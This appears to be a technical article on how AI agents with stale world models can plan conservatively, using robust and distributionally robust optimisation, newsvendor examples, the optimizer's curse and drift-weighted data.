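# Conservative planning for AI agents with outdated world models

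## What goes wrong when an agent plans with an outdated model

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as ordering stock, booking freight, editing code or moving a robot arm. To choose between actions, it needs to predict where each one leads, and its world model is whatever supplies those predictions. Conservative planning means picking actions that still turn out tolerably when the predictions are wrong, even if other actions would do somewhat better when the predictions are right. This tradeoff has been studied for decades in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions about things like stock, transport and staffing. Methods from that field guard against the worst case in a set of possible values (an uncertainty set) or in a set of probability distributions (an ambiguity set). They are relevant to AI agents because an agent may well be planning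 with a model that was once accurate and no longer is.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that "world model" means different things in different fields. The common core is a function that predicts the next state from a state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also requires the model to cover the parts of the world that the agent cannot see and how the agent's observations arise from them. Taken broadly, a world model may be a neural network, a written table of delivery times or a note that the agent saved last month. A model is stale if it was accurate when made but the world has since changed and no longer matches it. That change is called drift. The nominal plan is the plan that would be best if the model were exactly right.

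### Where an agent's model ages

A language model learns mostly from text collected up to a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. Developers seldom update a model after releasing it because, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025), retraining a large model is often impractical, and feeding it new data bit by bit can damage what it has already learned. Its knowledge therefore becomes more outdated the longer it stays in use. According to the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model has training data up to June 2026, came out on 1 September 2026 and will not retire before September 2027, when its newest knowledge will be at least fourteen months old. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic offered alongside it, had a cutoff of February 2025.

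A model's cutoff date somewhat overstates how current its knowledge is. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on current medical guidelines fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. A likely reason is that people have had less time to write about recent things. *LibEvoBench* (2026) compared software interfaces that keep changing with ones that do not. On the changing ones, scores fell by 4.8 points across releases from before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points beyond it. Scores on the stable ones stayed flat, so the passage of time lowered them only where the interfaces kept changing.

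Outdated memories are harder to notice. For example, an agent may have a note that its user drives to the office, and the user later mentions having moved to another city. The note is probably out of date, even though nobody has contradicted it. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice such cases.

An observation can also go out of date within a single task. By default, language-model agents act as if no time has passed between messages, which *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) calls temporal blindness. An agent may answer with a seat count it looked up an hour ago. It may also make the opposite mistake and look up a fixed fact, such as the radius of the Earth, twice. Always checking again would therefore waste time and money. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes agents that keep retrying a blocked route because they planned it before the blockage.

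Robots and game-playing programs often use their own experience to learn a model of dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Moerland, Broekens and colleagues illustrate how such a model becomes outdated. They fitted a small neural network to 150 data points, changed the underlying dynamics, drew 50 points from the new dynamics and refitted the network to all 200, treating old and new points alike. The new curve matched the new dynamics badly because it still had to pass near the old points.

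### Four kinds of error

An outdated model is only one cause of wrong predictions, and remedies for the other causes may not work for this one. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) classifies the sources of uncertainty for physicists who use machine learning, and its distinctions also apply to a newsstand.

Suppose daily demand at the stand averages 100 copies with a standard deviation of 30, and the owner knows both numbers. On Tuesday, 150 people want a paper. The owner's model is still correct. The extra demand is random noise, which no amount of data will remove.

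Another owner opened last week and has only three days of sales, averaging 120. Three-day averages have a standard deviation of about 17, so an average of 120 is not unusual when the true average is 100. This owner has too little data, and a few more months of records will fix that.

A different stand sells about 60 copies on each weekday and 200 on Saturdays and Sundays. Its owner describes demand with a single bell curve. Even with ten years of fresh records, the curve will centre on 100, although daily sales are hardly ever near that number. The model is misspecified, meaning that its form cannot match the world at any setting of its parameters. Only a different form will help, in this case one curve for weekdays and another for weekends.

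In the final case, an owner has two years of records and the right form of model, and has correctly estimated the mean at 100. Then the rival stand across the road closes and the mean rises to 160. The model is now stale, and more of the old records would only narrow the estimate around the wrong number. Haußmann and colleagues classify this case as domain shift and warn that most methods for putting error bars on a prediction assume that future data will come from the same source as past data. The error bars therefore may not widen when the world changes, even though the estimate is now wrong.

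The remedies for scarce data and outdated data also conflict. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2026) notes that a long history gives a more precise estimate but biases it towards outdated regimes, while a short one is current but noisy. The owner also can't tell from one bad day which kind of error is responsible. Demand reaches 150 about one day in twenty when its mean is 100, and more than half the time when its mean is 160.

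### The newsvendor problem

The newsstand is operations research's standard small example of deciding before the facts are in. The vendor orders $q$ copies in the morning, then learns the demand $d$. Each missed sale costs $b$ and each unsold copy costs $h$. In the notation of An, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions*, the day's cost is

$$b\,(d-q)^+ + h\,(q-d)^+,$$

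where $x^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The best order follows from asking whether one more copy is worth having. It saves $b$ if demand exceeds the order and wastes $h$ if not, so the vendor should keep adding copies until the two expected amounts balance. That happens at the order $q^*$ for which

$$P(d \le q^*) = \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

In words: stock up to the quantile of demand given by the shortage cost divided by the sum of shortage and surplus costs.

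If a missed sale costs 9 and an unsold copy costs 1, the ratio is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so the vendor wants enough stock to cover demand on nine days out of ten. If demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, that takes about 138 copies, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The expected cost is about 53 a day, mostly from an average of about 40 unsold copies.

If the true mean rises to 160 and the agent still orders 138, then on an average day it misses about 26 sales and has 4 copies left over, and its expected cost rises to about 236. An agent that knew of the change would order 198 and have an expected cost of 53 again, so the outdated mean accounts for the whole increase. The old order included a safety margin of 38 copies, but the rule had sized that margin for noise around a correct mean, not for an error in the mean itself.

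An outdated model does more damage when demand has risen than when it has fallen, because shortages cost nine times as much as surpluses. The old order costs about 126 a day if mean demand rises by only 40, and about 79 if it falls by 40.

It can be hard to judge a forecast's quality from the method used to make it. An and colleagues forecast daily customers at two shops of the Rossmann drugstore chain, using the same method over the same months. At one shop, a policy that ignored the forecasts had a newsvendor cost of \$28,303, and relying on them cut this to \$14,454. At the other, relying on them raised the cost from \$23,460 to \$35,600.

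### Decisions in sequence

A newsvendor's order today does not change tomorrow's problem. Most agents have no such luck, since each action leaves them somewhere new. The usual description of their situation is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a table of transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action and not on how the agent got there. The value of a state, if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, satisfies

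$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Under this formula, the agent takes the action whose immediate reward plus later value is highest on average.

An agent with a stale model solves the equation with an old $T$. Because $V$ appears on both sides, an error about one transition spreads to the value of every state from which the agent might reach that transition. Moerland and colleagues describe a related problem with learned models. A planner that looks several steps ahead uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so small errors accumulate until the predicted path diverges from the real one.

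### The optimizer's curse

The $\max$ in the formula also leads the planner to overestimate the option it chooses, even if the model's errors average out to zero. When a planner scores many options and takes the best, it is more likely to choose one whose score is too high, so the chosen option does worse on average than its score predicted. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

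With three options of equal true value, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It shrinks when one option is better than the others. The correction to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they lie two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation. With thirty options of equal true value, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook calculation that the original paper quotes.

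The planner may also choose the wrong option, which is a more serious problem than disappointment. A reader's comment under the same article describes ten boxes of coins, each with an estimate on its lid. The first box is labeled 50 and holds 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their estimates are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest is 60. A chooser who picks the box with the highest estimate gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

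In a sequence of decisions, the curse can lead an agent to choose the wrong action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example in which turning right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Turning left leads to a choice among many actions, each worth −0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 1. Turning right is better, but if an agent tries ten of the actions on the left once each, the best of them will look worth about 1.4.

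Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. This works if the planner knows how noisy its estimates are. A planner with an outdated model probably doesn't, because it also estimated the noise from the old data.

A good fit to past data is no protection either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated an algorithm that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The usual evaluation method, which uses a model fitted to past data to predict how well the new assignments would do, still showed gains of around 60%. Published studies had reported gains of 22–75%. Those published gains may still be real, and one of the teams has since produced estimates that do not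 rely on a model, but the simulation shows that the usual evaluation method is unreliable.

Searching harder can make a planner's results worse when its model is wrong. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that plan by trying out thousands of action sequences in a learned visual model and keeping the one whose predicted outcome looks most like the goal. If $N$ candidates are about equally good in reality and the model's errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chosen sequence looks better than it is by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, errors of this sort outweighed the real differences between candidates. The planner's score separated successes from failures well when applied to real outcomes (0.94, where 0.5 is chance), but barely at all when applied to the model's predictions (0.54). In one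 task, the model predicted an open door, but the door stayed half shut.

Jia and colleagues then removed the model from the decision. They averaged the 30 most similar human or scripted demonstrations and executed the result, which solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among demonstrations.

Searching less is not always better. On PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the model was good enough but the search was too weak. In 17 of 20 failures, the model scored a known solution above all 900 recorded candidates. Yet when Jia and colleagues degraded only the model, by storing its numbers at lower precision, the PushT failures also became scoring failures. These models were inaccurate away from their training data rather than outdated, but an agent whose world has changed is in much the same position.

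Not every error contributes to the curse. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) shows that an error shared by all candidates hardly changes their ranking, unless it is about as large as their distance from the goal. For example, if fuel prices have risen and every route costs 50 more than the model predicts, the cheapest route is still the cheapest. A bridge closure may change which route is cheapest because it affects only the routes that use the bridge.

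### When the worse plan is the better one

If the vendor with the old model orders 170 copies instead of 138, its expected cost under that model rises from 53 to 71 a day. But if mean demand has moved to 160, ordering 170 copies costs 86 a day, while ordering 138 costs 236. The larger order is cheaper on average once the chance of such a move exceeds about 11%.

The evidence on conservative planning needs to show when a plan that is worse under the model is better in the world. For the vendor, the calculation is simple, but it requires the probability that the mean has moved and the size of the change, and an agent with an outdated model knows neither.

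## Theory: choosing one action against the worst plausible case

Robust optimisation asks less of the planner than a probability of change. The planner states which values the unknown quantities might take, and that range is the uncertainty set. It then picks the action whose worst result over the set is best:

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{u\in\mathcal U}\ r(x,u).$$

Here $x$ is the action, $u$ is the unknown quantities, $\mathcal U$ is the uncertainty set and $r$ is the result. The idea also covers hard limits, such as a budget or the capacity of a truck. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) gives a general form, in which a robust plan minimizes the objective while staying within every limit for every value in the set.

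In the newspaper vendor example, each copy short costs 9 and each surplus copy costs 1. Suppose demand could lie anywhere between 40 and 160, two standard deviations either side of the old mean of 100. An order of $q$ copies then costs $9(160-q)$ if demand is 160 and $q-40$ if demand is 40. Both costs are 108 for an order of 148 copies, whereas the nominal order of 138 could cost 198.

If the model is right, ordering 148 instead of 138 raises the expected cost from 53 to 55 a day. That difference of 2 is the price of robustness, which is the performance given up under a correct model to protect against an incorrect one. If mean demand has risen to 160, ordering 148 instead of 138 lowers the cost from 236 to 177 a day.

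### How many things can go wrong at once

An agent usually faces many unknowns at once. Say it has to buy 100 parts for a repair job. Its year-old price list puts each part at \$100, but any price may now be up to \$20 higher or lower. The agent must decide how much money to set aside beyond the listed total of \$10,000.

Soyster (1973, *Operations Research*) protected against every parameter taking its worst value at once. For the parts, that means a reserve of \$2,000, which is always enough as long as each price stays within its range. But if the price errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the agent will hardly ever need more than a fraction of the money.

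Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the planner choose how many parameters may go bad, a number they write as $\Gamma$. The agent's spending limit becomes

$$\sum_i a_i x_i \;+\; \max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\ \sum_{i\in S}\hat a_i x_i \;\le\; B,$$

where $a_i$ is the listed price of part $i$, $\hat a_i$ the largest error in it, $x_i$ the number bought, $B$ the money available and $S$ any group of at most $\Gamma$ parts. Setting $\Gamma$ to 0 gives the nominal plan. Setting it to $n$, the number of uncertain parameters, gives Soyster's. With $\Gamma = 30$ the agent reserves 30 × \$20 = \$600. If the original problem was a linear program, a kind that computers solve quickly even at large sizes, then so is the protected version.

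The plan may survive even if more than 30 prices rise, because others may have fallen. The chance that the money runs out is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right),$$

which for $n=100$ and $\Gamma=30$ is $e^{-4.5}$, or about 1.1%. The true chance is often far smaller. If each price is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, \$600 is more than five standard deviations of the total error, and the agent would overspend about once in ten million jobs.

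This bound assumes that each value stays inside its range, that the errors are independent, and that each error is as likely to be positive as negative. An outdated price list can easily break the last two assumptions. Suppose inflation has raised prices by 8% on average. Every price may still be inside its range, but the expected bill is now \$10,800, and the \$600 reserve almost certainly fails. A hundred errors of \$8 equal 40 errors of \$20, and the plan allowed for only 30. Soyster's reserve would have been enough. A small budget $\Gamma$ is sufficient when errors are independent because they tend to cancel, but the errors in an outdated model often have a common cause and are all in the same direction.

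The saving also depends on having many uncertain parameters. The sum of $n$ independent errors grows roughly as $\sqrt n$, while the worst case grows as $n$. To bring the bound down to 1%, a planner with 10,000 uncertain parameters needs $\Gamma$ of about 303, or 3% of them. With 100 parameters it needs 30%, and with 10 it needs 96%, which is almost as conservative as Soyster's plan.

Bertsimas and Sim measured how much this protection reduces the value of the solution to a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable load that fits a weight limit. Their example had 200 items, and each weight could be off by up to 10%. The probabilities below come from a tighter bound that they also derived under the same assumptions.

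| $\Gamma$ | Chance of exceeding the weight limit, at most | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14.1 | 18% | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.6% | 1.54% |
| 82.0 | 5 in a billion | 3.29% |
| 200 (Soyster) | 0 | 5.50% |

Getting most of the useful protection means giving up about 1.5% of the value. Full protection means giving up more than three times as much, and if the assumptions hold, it removes only the 0.6% risk at 36.8. If the scales have started to read too low, that risk is no longer 0.6%, and the extra 4% of value may be worth giving up.

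Bertsimas and colleagues tested how well portfolio methods work when the model is slightly wrong. Their investor divides money between ten market indices and cash, and wants a high expected return with a small chance of losing money. One method computed the exact tradeoff from 300 months of past returns. Three robust methods replaced the probability of loss with an uncertainty set, one of them a budget set like the one above. When future returns matched the past exactly, the exact method did best, but it lowered the chance of loss by at most 2–3% compared with the robust methods. When the researchers changed every return at random by up to 2%, at least one robust method beat the exact portfolio at every level of return. These changes barely affected the budget portfolios, which had looked too conservative when the model was right.

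This result comes from a single random trial, though the paper describes such results as typical. The changes were also independent of each other, so they resembled noisy data more than a market that has moved in one direction.

### Worst case over distributions

An uncertainty set makes no distinction between a demand of 160 that turns up once a year and one that turns up every week. Distributionally robust optimisation does. The planner names a set of probability distributions, the ambiguity set $\mathcal P$, and minimises the expected cost under the worst of them:

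$$\min_{q}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_P\bigl[b\,(d-q)^+ + h\,(q-d)^+\bigr].$$

The oldest example is a newsvendor problem. In *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, Scarf (1958) assumed that the vendor knows the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand but nothing else about its distribution. The ambiguity set therefore contains every distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

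A short derivation gives the best order. The day's cost can take the form

$$\frac{b+h}{2}\,|d-q| \;+\; \frac{b-h}{2}\,(d-q),$$

which equals $b(d-q)$ when demand exceeds the order and $h(q-d)$ when it doesn't. The expected value of the second term depends only on the mean, so it is the same for every distribution in the set. For the first term, the average size of a quantity never exceeds its root mean square, and the root mean square of $d-q$ is $\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}$. A distribution with just two possible demands, equally far from $q$ on either side, reaches this limit. The worst expected cost is therefore

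$$\frac{b+h}{2}\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}\;-\;\frac{b-h}{2}\,(q-\mu).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$q^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{b}{h}}-\sqrt{\frac{h}{b}}\right).$$

With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 30 and a cost ratio $b/h$ of 9, the order is 100 + 15 × (3 − 1/3) = 140. In the worst distribution, demand is 90 on nine days out of ten and 190 on the tenth. The vendor's expected cost is then 90 a day, and no other order guarantees a lower expected cost.

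This is almost the same as the 138 that the normal distribution gives. The two orders differ much more when shortages are very expensive. At a ratio of 99, the normal model gives 170 and Scarf's rule gives 248. Under the normal model, demand exceeds 170 on one day in a hundred, but if only the mean and standard deviation are known, it could do so on about 15% of days. If demand really is normal, the larger order raises the expected cost from 80 to 148 a day.

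If surplus costs nine times as much as shortage, as it might for a perishable product with a thin margin, the rule gives 60 copies, well below the mean. When the two costs are equal, it gives exactly 100, however large the standard deviation. Caution can therefore mean more stock or less, and an agent told to "be careful" can't determine which unless it also knows what each kind of mistake costs.

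Scarf's rule protects against any shape of distribution, but it assumes the mean is correct, and a stale model's mean is likely to be wrong. If mean demand has risen to 160, ordering 140 costs 225 a day, only slightly less than the 236 for the nominal order.

The vendor can enlarge the ambiguity set to include every distribution with a mean from 100 to 160 and a standard deviation of 30. For any order, the worst mean is then either 100 or 160. An order of about 177 makes the worst-case expected cost equal at both means. The table compares expected daily costs for three true means when demand is normal with a standard deviation of 30.

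| Plan | Order | True mean 60 | True mean 100 | True mean 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 138 | 79 | 53 | 236 |
| Scarf's rule, mean 100 | 140 | 80 | 53 | 225 |
| Robust, demand from 40 to 160 | 148 | 88 | 55 | 177 |
| Means from 100 to 160 | 177 | 117 | 77 | 71 |

The widest plan costs 24 a day more than the nominal one if nothing has changed, and saves 165 a day if the mean has risen to 160. But its set contained only increases, and it does worst of the four plans if demand has fallen to 60. It also guarantees little if the mean has risen above the set's upper end. With a true mean of 220, ordering 177 costs about 400 a day. A robust plan's guarantee covers only the changes in its set, so whoever chooses the set needs some idea of what might change.

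### Sets built from a distance

A planner can define an ambiguity set, a set of plausible distributions, instead of listing the possible changes one by one. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (Kocuk, 2020) describes two main ways to build one. The first fixes or limits moments such as the mean and variance, as in Scarf's problem. The second includes every distribution within a certain distance, called the radius, of an estimated distribution. How this second kind of set treats old data depends on how the planner measures distance.

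A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. If $\hat p_s$ is the estimated probability of outcome $s$ and $p_s$ is its probability under another distribution, then

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_s p_s\log\frac{p_s}{\hat p_s}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and grows as $p$ gives more probability to outcomes that are rare under $\hat p$. If the vendor estimates $\hat p$ from past frequencies, a demand that never occurred has $\hat p_s = 0$. Any distribution that gives that demand a positive probability is then infinitely far from $\hat p$, so the set excludes it at every finite radius.

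Suppose daily sales in the records ran from 30 to 170. Every distribution in the set, including the worst case, is a mixture of days that have already happened, so the vendor will never order more than 170. Kocuk computes that a set of this kind stops growing when its radius reaches the logarithm of one over the smallest observed frequency. At that point the set contains every distribution over the recorded demands, and the vendor orders 156. But if the mean has risen to 160, demand will exceed 170 on 37% of days.

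The divergence isn't symmetric, and putting the estimate first changes which distributions the set contains. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) uses $D(\hat p\,\|\,p)$, which stays finite as long as $p$ gives some probability to every outcome in the records, so the set can include distributions that also give probability to unseen outcomes. A radius of 0.05 allows just under 5% of the total probability to move to a demand that was never recorded. The planner must still specify which demands are possible. Without an upper limit on demand, the worst expected cost would be infinite, because the set would allow a small probability of an arbitrarily large demand.

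Van Parys and colleagues also proved that this version is optimal. They considered every continuous way of estimating costs from data for which the chance of disappointment, meaning that the chosen plan costs more than predicted, shrinks at a given exponential rate as data accumulate. Among these methods, the set built from $D(\hat p\,\|\,p)$ overestimates costs the least. But the theorem assumes that the records and the future come from the same distribution, so it shows how best to protect against having too little data, not against the world having changed since the data were collected.

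A divergence set can exclude the new distribution even when the change is tiny. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) points out that two distributions may differ only by a small shift and still be infinitely far apart. If demand used to be 90, 100 or 110 and is now 91, 101 or 111, the change hardly matters to the vendor, but the old and new distributions have no outcome in common, so the divergence between them is infinite in either direction.

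The Wasserstein distance handles shifts better. It treats a distribution as a pile of sand and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, with work being the amount moved times the distance. In symbols,

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{\gamma}\,|\xi-\xi'|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing outcomes $\xi$ of $P$ with outcomes $\xi'$ of $Q$. Raising every day's demand by one copy gives a distance of 1. Raising it by 60 gives 60, and raising it by 60 on one day in ten gives 6. The radius is in copies of the newspaper, so the vendor can have an opinion about it.

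This set doesn't change the vendor's best order, although it looks like the right tool for drift. Moving demand by one copy can add at most 9 to the cost. For any order, some distribution in the set reaches that rate by moving a small probability to a very high demand. The worst expected cost is therefore the ordinary expected cost plus 9 times the radius, whatever the vendor orders, so the best order is still 138. With a radius of 60, the set contains the world in which mean demand has risen to 160, but this only raises the vendor's worst-case cost estimate to 593 a day. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found the same behaviour in a similar inventory problem over a wide range of radii, and suggest that this set may be a poor choice there.

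The right change can be in the set and still have no effect on the plan if another change in the set is worse and hurts every plan equally. The narrower set, with means from 100 to 160, did better because it left out the absurd demands but still included the right change.

Different sets also guard against different faults in the data. According to Bennouna and Van Parys, divergence sets deal efficiently with small samples, and Wasserstein sets with small errors in each measurement. Neither handles the other fault well, so they built a set that handles both and also allows a small fraction of the records to be completely wrong. In a test on real stock prices, it gave a better balance of risk and return than the alternatives. The allowance for wrong records comes closest to addressing the problem of old data, but it covers only a small fraction of them, and after a lasting change most records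 may be misleading.

### Are these plans too conservative?

A mildly robust plan can make costs less variable while raising the average only slightly. Kocuk fitted ordinary and robust plans to 100 simulated days, then compared them on 100 other days from the same distribution. In one newsvendor test, where demand followed a Poisson distribution with mean 5, the ordinary plan ordered 4 units and a mildly robust one ordered 5. The average cost rose by about 2%, from 7.59 to 7.73, while its standard deviation fell by 21%. A more robust plan ordered 6, which raised the average cost by 11% and cut the standard deviation by 39%.

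A second problem was where to open warehouses. The ordinary plan opened one cheap site in the middle, while the robust plan opened two more expensive sites, each close to a cluster of customers. With Poisson demand, the robust plan raised the average cost from 24.96 to 24.99 but cut the standard deviation from 2.67 to 0.74. The trade-off was less favorable with uniformly distributed demand, where the robust plan cost 6% more on average but cut the average cost in the worst tenth of outcomes from 29.19 to 26.10.

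Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, explain why a little robustness tends to be cheap. Instead of fixing a radius, they look for the distribution with the lowest expected reward after adding a penalty that grows with its distance from the estimate, so distant distributions count for less. A parameter $\delta$ sets the amount of robustness, and a larger $\delta$ makes the penalty smaller. At $\delta=0$ there is none. For small $\delta$, if the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the robust planner is maximising approximately

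$$\text{mean reward} \;-\; \frac{\delta}{2}\times\text{variance of reward}.$$

The nominal plan maximizes the mean reward, so a small step of size $\delta$ away from it lowers the mean only in proportion to $\delta^2$. The variance is usually not at its minimum there, so the same step can lower it in proportion to $\delta$, which is much larger than $\delta^2$ when $\delta$ is small. This argument requires a smooth, concave reward (one with diminishing returns) and applies only to small amounts of robustness.

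The vendor's numbers follow the same pattern. Raising the order from 138 to 145 increases the expected cost by 2% and cuts the variance by 31%. Raising it from 138 to 155 cuts the variance by 54%, but the expected cost is then 12% above the minimum.

An agent with a stale model needs a lower average cost in the changed world, rather than a smaller variance as such. The two are connected, because when a plan's costs vary widely, a small error in the probabilities of the extreme outcomes changes the average a lot. For the vendor, the seven extra copies cost about 1 a day if nothing has changed and save 41 a day if the mean has risen to 160, so they are worth ordering once the chance of such a rise exceeds about 3%. The order of 170 considered earlier needed a chance of 11%, so a little caution is easier to justify than a lot.

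Gotoh and colleagues tested this on investment portfolios. They divided money between ten American industries using 50 months of returns, from April 1968 to June 1972, which is very little data for ten related quantities. At $\delta=3$, they estimated that robustness cut the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and the average utility by 0.07%. They judged that a $\delta$ between 2 and 5 was reasonable, and that the trade-off between variance and average utility got steadily worse beyond that range.

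They then tested the portfolios on three later periods of 50 months, ending in March 1985. The returns were real and came from years not used to fit the model, so this is better evidence on outdated models than a simulation with a fixed distribution. As $\delta$ rose, both the variance and the average of the returns fell in each period.

A robust plan occasionally does better on average too. In a model for diagnosing breast cancer, a small amount of robustness improved the average score by an estimated 1.1% and cut its variance by 33%. Gotoh and colleagues show that such gains are small and unreliable, and that they vanish as the amount of data grows. Tuning the radius for the best average may therefore give a radius of zero, as it would have for the portfolios.

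### Choosing the radius

A popular rule sets the radius so that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. For the portfolios, those levels correspond to $\delta$ of 55, 58 and 63, all more than ten times the reasonable range, and the choice between 90% and 99% hardly mattered. The resulting portfolios had low variance in the later periods but substantially lower average utility.

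The rule goes wrong because it doesn't depend on the decision being made. To contain the true distribution, the set has to be right about every aspect of how ten industries move together, including many that make no difference to a good portfolio. In Van Parys and colleagues' theorem, the radius is the rate at which the chance of disappointment shrinks, and they don't treat it as a confidence level either.

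For an agent with an outdated model, the same rule can instead make the set too small. The vendor with two years of records can be 95% confident that the old mean was between 97.8 and 102.2. Guarding against that range adds about two copies to the order, but the rival stand's closure moved the mean by 60. A confidence level describes uncertainty about the distribution that produced the records, so with plenty of records the set shrinks to almost nothing, however old they are.

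Gotoh and colleagues choose the radius by resampling instead. The planner draws many data sets of the original size from its records, with repetition allowed. It computes a plan for each data set at each value of $\delta$ and evaluates every plan on the full records. Averaging the results gives a curve of mean against variance, and the planner picks a point before the mean begins to fall steeply. Unlike a confidence level, this method takes the decision into account. But every resampled day comes from the old records, so the curve can't show how much protection the planner would need if the world changed.

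### What a plan is robust against

People often call one plan more robust than another without a measure of robustness. Gotoh and colleagues, in their later paper on robustness measures, propose one that they call worst-case sensitivity. It is the rate at which a plan's worst expected cost rises as the ambiguity set starts to grow from a single distribution:

$$S = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{\text{worst expected cost at radius }\varepsilon\;-\;\text{expected cost}}{g(\varepsilon)}.$$

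The function $g$ adjusts for how fast costs rise under the chosen distance. For smooth divergences, $g$ is $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. For total variation, which measures how much probability has moved between outcomes, the sensitivity is half the gap between the highest and lowest cost. For the Wasserstein distance, it is the steepest rate at which the cost can rise as the unknown quantity changes. In the vendor's case, that rate is 9 for every order, which is why the chosen order didn't change.

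Because each set has its own measure, two robust plans can change the nominal plan in opposite directions. In one example, a shop buys an item for 2 and sells it for 10, and each missed sale costs an additional 4. Demand usually averages 10, but one time in ten it comes from a distribution that averages 100. The nominal order is 24 items, while the robust order is 44 with a set based on a smooth divergence and 18 with a set that only limits how much any probability can increase.

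The nominal order's main weakness is the rare day of very high demand. Ordering 44 shortens that tail of large losses. Ordering 18 reduces the spread among the good outcomes but makes the large losses worse, so it is less robust than the nominal plan by the divergence measure. Gotoh and colleagues recommend checking where the nominal plan's costs spread out before choosing a set. An agent could do this with its own model by listing the most harmful outcomes and checking whether the proposed set makes them more likely.

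In the same shop, reducing the sensitivity by about a tenth, from 211 to 190, lowers the expected profit by 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. At an order of 44, the expected profit is only 3.3. The theory that a little robustness lowers expected profit only slightly applies to very small steps, and in this shop the loss grows quickly.

When the price is that high, changing the terms of the problem may work better than adjusting the radius. Gotoh and colleagues let the shop pay a fee in advance for the right to return unsold items, which brings in money when sales are poor. With a fee equal to the average refund, the expected profit at an order of 44 stays at 3.3, and the sensitivity falls from 186 to 178. A real supplier would probably charge more, which would reduce the benefit. A travel-booking agent does the same kind of thing when it pays extra for a refundable ticket.

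## Theory: how caution should grow as data age

Confidence levels and resampling both treat a two-year-old record and yesterday's record as equally good guides to tomorrow. If the world drifts, the planner has to decide how far to trust each record and how large a radius to keep for changes that no record shows yet. Keehan and colleagues answer both questions from one assumption, that the planner can put an upper bound on how far the world moves in a given time.

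Their planner has one observation from each past period, such as one day's demand at a newsstand. Each observation comes from its own distribution, which the planner doesn't know. The planner does know that the distribution of the $k$-th most recent observation is within a Wasserstein distance $\theta_k$ of the distribution that will produce the next one. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The list $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ is called the drift profile. In the linear profile, $\theta_k = k\rho$, where $\rho$ is the most the distribution can move in one period. If mean demand can move by at most one copy a day and nothing else about demand changes, the thirtieth most recent observation comes from a distribution at most 30 copies away from tomorrow's.

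### Sampling error against drift

The planner gives the $k$-th most recent record a weight $w_k$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and centres its ambiguity set on the weighted records. Two numbers describe any choice of weights. The effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2},$$

is the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate. Four records with equal weights count as four. If the latest gets 0.7 and the other three get 0.1 each, they count as only 1.9. The weighted cumulative drift,

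$$D = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k,$$

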